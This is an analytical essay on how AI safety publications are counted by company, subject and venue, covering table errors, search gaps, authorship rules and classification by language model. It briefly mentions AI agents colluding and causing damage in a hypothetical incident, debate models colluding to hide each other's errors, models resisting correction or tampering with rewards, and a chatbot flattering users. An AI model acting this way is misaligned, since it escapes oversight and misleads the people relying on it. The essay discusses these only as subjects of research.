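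The count for Meta is the least reliable, and finding out how much the company publishes on societal risks will require another source. Strauss and colleagues did not search Meta's website, and they warn that the sample probably understates the companies' impact as a result. OpenAlex's coverage of arXiv should have reduced the number of missed papers, but 64 papers in just over five years seems very few for a company with a large research laboratory that publishes openly. Strauss and colleagues also set Meta aside in a note on publications per year.

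The data on individual papers also have gaps. The sample has no abstracts for 92 papers, so the searches covered only their titles. It includes one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training language models to follow instructions, only in an earlier version without citation data. Strauss and colleagues put that paper's citations at 13,000, while all of OpenAI's papers in the sample have a total of 17,709 after the adjustment for authorship. The missing citation data have little effect on the counts of papers, but they make comparisons based on citations unreliable.

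### Errors in the tables

Some figures in the paper do not agree with one another. The most alarming case turns out to be harmless. A row labelled "All Generative AI" gives 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers, which add up to 8,261 instead of 9,439. Adding the 1,178 safety papers gives exactly 9,439, so the row evidently contains only the papers that are not about safety. The figures adjusted for authorship have the same fault and the same solution:

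3,140 + 438 = 3,578 university papers

1,272 + 255 = 1,527 company papers

The totals behind the 4% and the 6% are therefore sound, but the wrong label may have caused a smaller error. Strauss and colleagues write that the universities usually publish 2.5 papers for each company paper, citing the totals of 3,578 and 1,527. The ratio of those totals is 2.3, but dividing the two figures in the mislabelled row gives 2.5.

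They then write that the gap widens to "3 or 5 times" for misinformation and medicine. Their own counts give larger ratios, 6.6 for misinformation and about 6 for medicine. The table lists 53 university papers on medicine and the text gives 57, which would change the rate only from 1.5% to 1.6%. The table's rows add up to 70 company papers and 220 university papers, while the text gives 67 and 217. Rounding in the eight rows or papers that fall into two areas could explain each difference of three.

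Later versions corrected at least one mistake. The April 2025 working paper by Strauss and colleagues described many high-risk areas as especially underrepresented in academic research, but its table showed the opposite. The May 2025 arXiv version replaces "Academic" with "Corporate" but keeps the two different figures for medicine. The AI Disclosures Project thanked a reader at Oregon State University for finding an error in the first working paper but did not specify the error. The journal article by Strauss and colleagues did not use a larger or newer sample.

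### Money or existential risk?

Strauss and colleagues give two explanations for the companies' priorities. One is commercial. The companies know the most about how their products go wrong, but they also have the most to lose by publishing it, since records of what a chatbot told its users could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Character.ai, which makes chatbots with personalities, was already being sued over claims that its products were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and AI developers were defending nearly 30 copyright cases.

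The other explanation is concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Strauss and colleagues argue that people with this concern see the model itself as the source of danger because it might one day act on its own, so they study the model before release and give less attention to the product around it. Strauss and colleagues point to OpenAI, which published work on the release and misuse of language models from 2019 to 2022 but, they argue, has since turned towards existential risks and profitable applications.

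The abstract of the April working paper by Strauss and colleagues included both of these explanations. The May version dropped them from the abstract but kept them in the text, and the abstract of the 2026 journal article includes them again.

The counts cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict a lot of research on alignment and testing. A company will study how to make models follow instructions whether it fears a rogue model or wants satisfied customers. The companies' lead on accuracy fits the commercial explanation better, but a company worried about liability should publish less on persuasion than a university does, and the behavioural rates are equal. In any case, six papers are too few to settle the question.

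The universities are not a clean comparison group either. Strauss and colleagues believe that concern with existential risk also spread to academia, naming centres at Berkeley and Stanford, both of which are in the sample. University researchers also lack data on how people use AI products, which could limit their research on societal risks even if they were eager to do it. Comparing companies that share one motive but differ in the other would help, but this would require results for each company. Internal documents or interviews with researchers about which projects their managers turned down would help more.

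In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that the model agreed with everything they said. The AI Disclosures Project attributes this to competition for market share, which it says led the company to release the update despite conflicting test results. It also reports the opposing view of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers it an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people online. OpenAI said that existing research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process. If so, the company was already studying the problem but failed to apply the research.

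Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders more access to data on high-risk uses, which could help under either explanation. Companies would provide privacy-protected logs, records of how the system handled requests, and documentation of the model's version, training and known limits. Academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Participating companies would need some protection from lawsuits over what the data revealed. The case for this access depends on who holds the data, not on whether the companies' share of papers is 4% or 12%.

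## Does it matter where the papers are looked for?

The 2024 mapping and the 2025 comparison drew on preprints, a research database and company websites, and both found little or nothing on multi-agent safety. Researchers who searched conference proceedings found some papers on the subject, but not many. Every source leaves out some kinds of work, and the gaps affect some companies and subjects more than others.

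### Peer-reviewed conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), which presents the conference tracker's results, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classed the paper as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, then assigned each of these to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper. Because the model read abstracts as well as titles, the tracker could include papers with no safety term in the title, which the mapping's arXiv search excluded.

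In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro used a similar method on ten conferences: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language technology, and three on ethics and society. They mainly asked whether safety research deals with racism and harm to Black communities, but they also sorted the papers by subject. A language model first screened 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, keeping doubtful cases. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

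| Subject of the safety papers | Conference tracker (3 conferences, 2019–2026) | *Whose Safety?* (10 conferences, 2020–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting hostile inputs) | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
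| Safeguards (filters and similar protections) | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people struggle to judge) | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| **Multi-agent safety** | **45 (1.9%)** | **19 (0.9%)** |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations (theory of how rational agents behave) | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
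| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 91 (4.2%) |
| Auditing by third parties | no such category | 13 (0.6%) |

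Multi-agent safety is in the middle of both lists, ninth of 17 subjects in the tracker and tenth of 19 in *Whose Safety?*. It is odd, though, that Silva and Oduro found only 19 papers on it at ten conferences when the tracker has 45 from three. The two studies read many of the same papers, and their totals for 2022 and 2023 are identical at the three conferences they share. Part of the gap must come from 2026, which only the tracker covers and which supplied over two-fifths of its safety papers. The rest probably comes from differences in how the two language models sorted papers by subject. Silva and Oduro had a second model re-sort a sample, and it chose the same broad group of subjects as the first for 85% of papers. That is good enough for interpretability, which has hundreds of papers, but the error could be large in a count of 19.

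These percentages help in judging the zero in the 2024 mapping. Suppose that company researchers were exactly as interested in multi-agent safety as the typical author of a conference safety paper, and treat the mapping's 80 papers as independent draws. At the tracker's rate, the chance that none of the 80 would be about multi-agent safety is

(1 − 45/2,328)^80 ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. At the lower rate in *Whose Safety?*, the chance is about one in two. The definitions and dates differ, so these are only rough figures. But even with a perfect search, a zero among 80 papers would be weak evidence that the companies pay the subject less attention than everyone else does.

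The tracker could in principle test this directly, but its write-up gives totals by subject and by organisation separately, so a reader can't tell how many of the 45 multi-agent papers have a company author. Someone could probably work it out, because the compilers have released all their data files and code, along with a searchable list of the 2,328 papers. The number would be small in any case. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, and if the overall multi-agent share of 1.9% held for those, about two would be multi-agent papers.

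### What peer review leaves out

The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submitted papers, and many safety researchers never submit to them. The tracker's compilers acknowledge that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety research. They recommend reading *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* as a study of how safety fits into the wider AI field, not as a survey of all safety research.

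Silva and Oduro also left out workshops and special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Leaving out the special tracks could particularly affect the count of multi-agent safety papers. DeepMind's Melting Pot, for example, is a collection of test scenarios, the kind of work that benchmark tracks are meant to publish.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched more widely in *AI Safety for Everyone*, though still mainly for peer-reviewed work. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic publications, for papers on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, several of them preprints. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383.

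Safety research looks different in this collection. The largest of the eight groups of papers deals with noise and outliers, for example how to train an image classifier when some of the labels are wrong. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, contains the papers on AI systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. None of the groups is about harm from interactions between AI systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh file some papers on safety and cooperation among several learning agents by method, under simulations of agents, so a reader who looked only at the list of risks would conclude that nobody had studied the subject.

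Societal-impact research was also less likely to qualify. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application and offered no wider lesson for AI safety, and they required authors to give the need for safe AI as a motivation. A study of how one hospital's chatbot affects its patients could be excluded on both grounds.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concede that safety research often appears first on arXiv, and that following citations from a few well-known papers doesn't replace searching it. They left out the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they describe as central to some communities of safety researchers. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI steadily publish research that a one-off review can't keep up with. Their search ended on 1 November 2023. These limits are reasonable for a paper about the breadth of academic safety research, but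 they make the review a poor guide to what the companies do.

### One word at different conferences

The tracker has no subject for societal impacts. Its language model would have put most papers on them under ethics and fairness or under general capabilities, and the write-up does not break either class down by subject.

*Whose Safety?* breaks down ethics papers by topic, and the mix depends heavily on the conference. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy. At FAccT and AIES, two conferences devoted to the social side of AI, they spread across governance, participation and accountability, topics that rarely appear at machine-learning conferences. An ethics paper at NeurIPS might prove that a training method reveals almost nothing about any one person in the data. One at FAccT might examine how people can challenge an algorithm's decision about them, or whether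 residents had a say before their city bought the system.

A claim that a company publishes a lot on ethics could therefore mean that its mathematicians work on privacy. Privacy research is valuable, but it is mostly about how to build a model rather than what models do to elections or jobs. Across all ten conferences, 187 papers cover misinformation and public discourse, 58 cover labour and data work, and 33 cover environmental and societal impact. These are the subjects closest to societal-impact research, and together they make up less than 7% of the ethics papers.

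The choice of conference also affects how much of this research a search can find. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of the papers in the study and 63 of the 2,182 safety papers, but about a third of the ethics papers. A search limited to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR therefore misses little technical safety research, but it misses a good deal of the work on governance or public participation.

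Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used. Only 0.8% of safety papers drew on systems in use, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. They also found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, though part of this difference arises because they define ethics as research on such harm. The low figure for deployed systems is more informative, because their definition of safety doesn't exclude such evidence. It suggests that the shortage of post-deployment research that Strauss and colleagues found at companies extends to conference safety research in general. *Whose Safety?* doesn't record where authors work, so it cannot show whether company researchers do better or worse than others.

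### Preprints and research databases

Searching preprints avoids the delay and selection of peer review, but it is hard to know when the search is complete because there is no conference programme to check it against. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship, used a set of 200 safety papers. One commenter on the study pointed to several organisations that keep current lists of their own papers, and guessed that adding those papers would bring the total to between 400 and 500. If that guess is right, the original set missed at least half.

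A database can also fail for a single company, as OpenAlex did for Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers post on arXiv, which OpenAlex mostly covers, so their papers are most likely in the database without a link to the company. If Strauss and colleagues had relied on OpenAlex alone, they would have reported zero Anthropic papers on every subject from alignment to copyright. That would obviously be a data error, but a zero for one company on one small subject would look much more believable, even if it had the same cause.

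The extra data used to fill this gap covered only Anthropic and OpenAI, so the comparison includes research that appears only on those two companies' own sites. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, it includes only what is in OpenAlex. If DeepMind researchers described an experiment on persuasion in a blog post and never wrote it up as a paper, the comparison would leave it out, whereas the same post from Anthropic would count.

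### Company websites

The company-website count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, relies entirely on what the companies list themselves. It uses the title and date of every publication on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and in DeepMind's index of papers. This gave 59 items from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 from Google DeepMind, whose index starts only in 2023.

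Google's language model Gemini then estimated, from the titles without abstracts, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to these yes-or-no results for each company to estimate how the share of safety research changed over time.

Anthropic's share of safety research fell over the period, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. These curves do not support the common ranking that puts Anthropic well ahead, and the author concludes that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. But the curves' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap, even with 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%.

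Anthropic's share of safety papers could also have fallen without any drop in its safety research. The author suggests that this research may have held steady while Anthropic's product teams began to publish more. The count also seems to have missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. These posts include the results of a trial in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. If Anthropic's safety researchers gradually moved their shorter pieces to that blog, the safety share on the main site would fall even if they were publishing more than before.

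We can't learn anything about multi-agent or societal-impact research from the count, because Gemini had only three labels to choose from. The labels also fit both subjects badly. Judging by titles, Gemini could easily label a report on how people use Claude at work "something else", and nothing in the title *Melting Pot 2.0* suggests safety.

How large a company appears can depend heavily on the source. In the 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind has almost 16 times as many papers as Anthropic (969 against 62), but in the website count it has fewer than three times as many items (233 against 86). The two ratios shouldn't be expected to match, because the 2025 comparison includes all of Google, covers different years from the website count and divides credit among co-authors. Still, they differ so much that a statement such as "DeepMind publishes more safety research than Anthropic" means very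 little unless the source is named.

### What counts as a paper?

Even on a company's own website, someone has to decide which items to include. Delaney and colleagues counted the Circuits Updates, a series of notes from Anthropic's interpretability researchers. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, Arthur Conmy objected that their mapping left out blog posts of a similar standard from his team at DeepMind, such as a progress report and an attempt to work out how a language model recalls facts. He estimated that the mapping had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output from the period, counting both papers and posts.

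Delaney replied that Anthropic's website linked to the Circuits Updates as a "paper". Even if DeepMind set a higher bar for using that word, he didn't want to judge this himself, so he let each company decide which of its work to call a paper.

That rule is easy to check, because anyone can see how a website labels an item, whereas two people could disagree about whether a blog post is as good as a paper. However, it makes the count depend on what each company calls its work. A company that calls its working notes papers gets a longer list than one that calls them posts, even if the notes are equally good. Delaney applied the rule to all three companies, although they use the word "paper" differently.

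Adding the two DeepMind posts would have a small effect on the overall results, raising interpretability's share of the mapping from 23.8% to 25.6%. Two posts on multi-agent safety would matter much more, because they would raise that category from zero to the same count as unlearning and safety by design. People may also be most likely to publish informally in small research areas, because they have early results and few colleagues to write for. If so, counting only papers will tend to undercount new subjects most.

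### System cards and incident reports

Some of the companies' most detailed evidence is in documents that aren't papers. Delaney and colleagues warn that they left out research that companies share in other forms. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from OpenAI and Anthropic but not the companies' system cards.

There are fair reasons to exclude system cards, since they accompany products, each describes a single model or family of models, and no independent reviewer has to approve them. But excluding them means that the same work may or may not count, depending on how the company presents it. For example, Google DeepMind researchers published their tests of how persuasive its models were in a paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Strauss and colleagues list that paper among their examples of behavioural research, but the same tests would not have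 counted in a system card.

Reports on misuse raise a similar problem for societal-impact research. An Anthropic report describes how people used Claude for recruitment fraud and to run networks of fake social media accounts for political influence. Strauss and colleagues cite it as evidence that the harm is real and that Anthropic's research has not kept pace. They may be right, but Anthropic's investigation of those accounts is itself work on how AI systems affect the public. Anthropic published the report as news, and did so in April 2025, just after the comparison's window closed. OpenAI published similar reports within the window, in October 2024 and February 2025, but it is unclear whether they qualified as research posts.

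The same problem could affect multi-agent safety. Suppose a company tests several hundred AI agents, each meant to work alone, and finds that they have contacted each other and caused damage together. The company publishes a report on the incident, and an independent organisation publishes its own investigation. Both documents would be direct evidence of harm from interactions between AI systems.

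Each of the existing counts could miss one or both documents. The conference tracker would miss both because neither is a conference paper. The 2024 mapping would include the company's report only if the company's website presented it as a paper. Strauss and colleagues might accept the report as a research post if the company were OpenAI or Anthropic. They would have to leave out the independent investigation unless someone from their eleven companies and universities had helped write it.

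Adding such documents to the existing totals wouldn't solve the problem, because a count of papers gives every item the same weight. A system card can report dozens of tests but would count as one item, and an investigation of several hundred agents would count the same as a short paper about two agents playing a bargaining game. To include this evidence properly, someone would have to read the documents and record which risks each company had tested or investigated, and how thoroughly.

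## Do authorship and subject rules change the result?

Two people who search the same source can publish different counts, because they may credit papers to different organisations and sort them into different subjects. The rule for crediting papers can more than double a company's total, but it changes a subject's share of that total only if company researchers have more outside co-authors on that subject than on others. The search terms and the subject categories affect the shares directly.

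### Who gets credit for a paper?

Suppose ten people write a paper, three at a company and seven at a university. There are three common rules for crediting the company.

| Rule | Who gets credit | Company's credit if its researcher is first author | Company's credit if a university researcher is first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Only the first author's organisation | 1 | 0 |
| Any author | Every organisation with an author, one whole paper each | 1 | 1 |
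| Fractional authorship | Every organisation, in proportion to its authors | 0.3 | 0.3 |

First-author counting is simple, but it leaves out nine of the researchers on a ten-author paper. Any-author counting shows how many papers a company's researchers have worked on, but it counts a paper written with a university twice, once for each institution. Fractional counting avoids this double counting by assuming that all ten authors did equal work.

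Real author lists can be harder to count. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and its two authors state that they contributed equally. Gyevnár, the first author, is at Carnegie Mellon University, while Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. DeepMind gets no credit for this paper under first-author counting and one paper under any-author counting. For fractional counting, Strauss and colleagues assign each author to a single organisation, preferring the eleven in their study to any other. Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind are both among the eleven, and the stated rule doesn't settle which comes first, so DeepMind could get half a paper or none. It would get half if Kasirzadeh's other affiliation were Oxford, which is not one of the eleven.

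Counting only the papers a company led, instead of every paper it appears on, can change the result a lot. In the conference tracker *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, Google DeepMind leads 42 safety papers but appears on 107. OpenAI appears on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The write-up doesn't include lead counts for those two, but DeepMind's is the third-highest, so neither can have led more than 42.

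The compilers used a language model to pick the organisation that had presumably led each paper, and they set a stricter standard for companies than for others. A single DeepMind researcher among university authors does not make DeepMind the leader. Mila, a research institute in Quebec, sometimes got the credit for papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, and MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, could get it from the acknowledgements alone. This uneven standard may be why Mila, with 46 papers, and MATS, with 48, are the two organisations ranked above DeepMind. The any-author figures are also incomplete, because the compilers think they missed about 10% of affiliations.

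In the 2025 comparison, switching from any-author counting to fractional authorship cuts the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438. The share of each group's output that is about safety hardly changes, because the switch also lowers the counts for other subjects. With the mislabelled totals corrected, the share rises from 15.1% to 16.7% for the companies and from 11.5% to 12.2% for the universities.

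### Do companies share this research with universities?

The proportions would change if company researchers usually worked on multi-agent or societal questions as secondary contributors to university projects. Counting papers by first author would then miss most of that work but include most of the companies' interpretability research.

There are some signs of this for multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues say one reason relevant papers are missing from their mapping is that the first author was from outside DeepMind. The report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues has seven DeepMind authors, but its first author is at Oxford. But DeepMind researchers led *Melting Pot 2.0*. These papers came to attention for other reasons, and a few examples can't establish a pattern.

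There is even less evidence for societal research. Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies they studied and universities on any subject, but their totals make this finding hard to trust. The 383 company papers and 795 university papers add up to 1,178, the number of safety papers in the whole sample. If papers with authors from both groups were counted once in each, the sum should be higher than the number of papers. Strauss and colleagues describe joint papers as few rather than absent, so they probably either placed each one in a single group or counted it twice in the 1,178.

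Other figures suggest that companies do work with outsiders. Counting each paper by its share of company authors reduces the total from 383 to 255, so company researchers make up, on average, two-thirds of the authors on a company safety paper. Many of the remaining third may be at universities other than the six in the study. The conference tracker also lists 65 DeepMind papers led by other organisations. Its compilers explain such cases by saying that company researchers co-write and mentor work that others lead.

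The data behind both studies are public, so someone could test whether multi-agent and societal research is unusually collaborative. For each subject in the 2025 comparison, they would divide the fractional count by the number of papers with any company author. A result well below two-thirds would mean that outsiders do more than their usual share of the work. In the tracker, they would compare the multi-agent papers that DeepMind led with those it only appears on, but the numbers would be tiny. At the subject's overall share of 1.9%, we should expect DeepMind to have led fewer than one multi-agent paper (42 × 0.019 ≈ 0.8), so we would learn very little from finding that it had led none.

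### What Conmy's check implies for other subjects

Arthur Conmy's check of DeepMind's interpretability research, in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, is the best test of the 2024 mapping's search terms. His estimate that the mapping had missed about half of this research is plausible. He linked to five missing papers and two blog posts, and of the 19 interpretability papers in the mapping, Anthropic produced at least 12, so at most seven can be from DeepMind.

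Delaney replied that most of the missing papers met neither search rule, and he agreed that this was a limitation. He reasonably chose not to add them, to keep the counts consistent between companies. Nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI had gone through their own company's output in the same way, so adding them would have raised DeepMind's total only because one of its researchers happened to comment.

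A count can be consistent between companies but not between subjects. Interpretability has a distinctive name and close ties to AI safety, so its papers should be among the easier ones to find by title. Multi-agent researchers write about cooperation, norms, bargaining and games. Delaney and colleagues note that some work by DeepMind's "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team is probably relevant, but that the team does not describe itself in terms of safety or large-scale risks. If a title search misses half of the interpretability papers, it will probably miss more than half of that team's relevant work.

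A search can miss a small category entirely. Suppose a company published five papers on a subject and the search finds each one independently. If the chance of finding each paper is one in two, the search would miss all five about 3% of the time. If the chance is one in five, that rises to about 33%. A multi-agent count of zero could therefore easily occur even if the company had published several such papers, while an interpretability count of zero would be very unlikely.

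Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked for a flowchart of how Delaney and colleagues had collected their papers, which reviews of this kind usually include. A chart with the number of papers at each step would show whether the search missed multi-agent papers or the team found them and judged them irrelevant to safety. In the second case, better search terms would not help, and the dispute would be about the definition of safety.

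### Papers with two subjects

The mapping assigns each paper the search finds to only one category. This can hide the multi-agent side of research such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Debate is meant to help people judge questions too hard for them to answer unaided, because each copy should expose the other's mistakes. The method fails if the copies collude, for instance by keeping quiet about each other's errors.

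A paper on preventing such collusion would be about both human feedback and multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues file debate under human feedback, so they would most likely count the paper there and not under multi-agent safety. They file adversarial training, which they name as another approach that collusion could undermine, under robustness. Human feedback and robustness together contain 41 papers. If one in ten of these had multi-agent safety as a second subject, that would be about four papers, or 5% of the 80. A more generous search might have added as many to the mapping. Nobody has published a count of second subjects, but the public file of automatic labels might be a place to start, because Conmy noticed that it gives two labels for at least some papers.

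A sorter can instead give a paper several labels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave each paper up to three detailed categories of risk or mitigation, so a paper on colluding debaters could count under both of its subjects. The shares then add up to more than 100%, and a paper that touches on a subject can count as much as one devoted to it. Several labels are better for a funder who wants to know whether anyone has studied a problem. Keeping one label, or dividing each paper's credit among its subjects, would be a fairer way to measure effort.

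The breadth of the categories also affects the result. Conmy complained that Delaney and colleagues had defined the human feedback category so broadly that it included almost any paper on adjusting a trained model that mentioned "aligning" something. He listed five papers, two of which he would count as interpretability only if that category were equally broad. Broadening one category brings in more papers, which raises its share and lowers every other category's share, even if no paper moves between categories.

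These problems especially affect societal research because it overlaps with so many other subjects. In the 2025 comparison, the post-deployment category includes the use of models for phishing, while the privacy and security category includes misuse by bad actors. A paper on AI-written phishing emails fits both. *Whose Safety?* counts a paper about harm that AI systems cause to people as ethics, and one about the misuse of highly capable systems as safety. A study of how propagandists could use a chatbot to mislead voters would have to go into one or the other. Silva and Oduro describe these definitions as their main design decision, since the language model that sorts the papers can't learn from the data what counts as safety.

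Even the line between multi-agent and societal research can vary between counts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers often treat people who use AI as agents in a multi-agent system. An experiment on how a chatbot influences its users could therefore fall under multi-agent safety in one count and societal impact in another.

### How reliable is sorting by language model?

Researchers used a language model for at least part of the sorting in all of these counts, but some checked its output much more thoroughly than others.

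| Count | What the language model did | Checking reported |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Assigned categories to papers | People reviewed every paper and made the final choice |
| Strauss and colleagues | Decided which papers were about safety and gave each a category | The model justified each choice, but no comparison with human labels |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Classified every paper from its title and abstract | The compilers refined their instructions and published the model's reasoning, but no agreement rate |
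| *Whose Safety?* | Screened and classified every paper from its title and abstract | A second model chose the same broad group for 85% of a sample |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Estimated the subject from the title alone | None described, though the author published the labels after a reader asked |

The mapping's human review is the most thorough check, and 80 papers are few enough to make it practical. The report describes people choosing the categories and then checking them with a language model, but in the discussion Delaney described people reviewing categories that GPT-4o had assigned. The order could matter because people who see a suggested label may be inclined to accept it. But the reviewers overruled GPT-4o at least twice. Conmy had spotted two papers that it had labelled as interpretability, and Delaney explained that the final list put one under safety by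 design and the other under human feedback.

Agreement between two models, as in *Whose Safety?*, is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and people, because both models could make the same mistake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared a model with people, though on a different task. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, score how far each safety paper engaged with AI ethics and how far it integrated ideas from that field, and do the reverse for ethics papers. They then scored 272 papers themselves. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree.

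Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Only the earlier, lower figures compare independent judgements, and they suggest caution about using a model unchecked for subtle distinctions. For the risk and mitigation categories, one of the two researchers labelled the papers by hand, in random order and with the list of categories shuffled each time.

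Classification can also begin with human judgement. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes the method of a research-tracking project linked to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Staff at the center first labelled articles by hand as AI safety or not and refined the definition over several rounds. The project then built a classifier from their labels. The labels don't make the definition correct, but they provide a way to test the software.

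Such tests matter most for small categories. The conference tracker has 45 multi-agent papers among 2,328 safety papers. If its model labeled every real multi-agent paper correctly but also gave that label to 1% of the other papers, only about 22 of the 45 would be real. If it mislabeled none of the other papers but missed half of the real ones, the true number would be 90. Either error would be hard to notice in a category as large as interpretability.

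### Which choices matter most?

The search terms probably matter most to the mapping's count of zero papers on multi-agent safety, because they are known to have excluded relevant papers and an entire DeepMind team works on related problems without using the language of safety. The rule of one category per paper comes next, and could matter even more if many papers on human feedback or robustness also examine interactions between models. The first-author rule probably matters less, because it affects only papers that a company's website doesn't link to. Using a language model to sort papers matters least because people reviewed all 80 of them, although in the conference tracker it could halve or double the multi-agent count.

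The finding that 4% of company papers deal with high-risk areas, however, depends most on the choice of areas and search words. Leaving out just one area, accuracy, would cut the figure by almost a third, and nobody knows how much the missing search terms would add.

In generative-AI papers with at least one company author, company researchers make up about 60% of the authors on average. If they made up only 45% in the high-risk areas, counting every paper with a company author equally would raise those areas' share from 4.4% to 5.9%. At the usual 60%, the share would not change.

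The 4% comes from a keyword search in which a paper can count in several areas, so the one-category rule and the language model don't affect it. But they could greatly change the count for the separate post-deployment category.

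## How much do the dates of the sample matter?

A count of AI safety papers soon goes out of date, even with ideal search terms and categories. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker, 1,743 (75%) date from 2025 and 2026, after the period covered by the 2024 mapping. The mapping includes no papers on multi-agent safety. It would probably include at least one if it covered later dates, because Google DeepMind researchers published a paper in December 2025 that seems to meet its rules.

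### Comparing the windows

| Count | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 mapping | January 2022 | July 2024 |
| 2025 comparison | January 2020 | March 2025 |
| Conference tracker | 2019 | ICML 2026 |
| Company-website count, OpenAI | 2016 | 2025 |
| Company-website count, Anthropic | 2021 | 2025 |
| Company-website count, Google DeepMind | 2023 | January 2026 at the latest |

Delaney and colleagues chose their dates to collect many papers while keeping the results current. Their window covers the 31 months from January 2022 to July 2024. The 2025 comparison covers about twice as many months, but it adds 24 months before that window and only eight after it. The yearly figures in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* show that the 24 earlier months add few safety papers.

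| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share of accepted papers | Share of all 2,328 safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 32.0% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 42.9% |

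Extending a count that starts in 2022 back to 2020 adds 57 of these papers, while extending it from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 adds 744. The 2025 comparison closed before any of that year's three conferences took place, so it misses most of this research despite its longer window. Researchers often post papers online months before a conference accepts them, so the comparison could have included some of the 2025 papers. But even if a third of them were online by March, 64% of the total would still have appeared too late to be included.

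These figures describe the whole field, and company research may have grown more slowly. The tracker's compilers checked the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders that includes the AI companies. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable full texts. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no link to the listed organisations.

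The mix of subjects changed as well. Resistance to hostile inputs was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring grew from almost nothing. A count that stopped in 2022 would have a different largest subject, even with the same search and categories.

The tracker's 1.9% share for multi-agent safety mostly reflects 2025 and 2026, when three-quarters of the papers appeared. If multi-agent papers were rarer before 2025, the mapping's count of zero is even less surprising than that share suggests.

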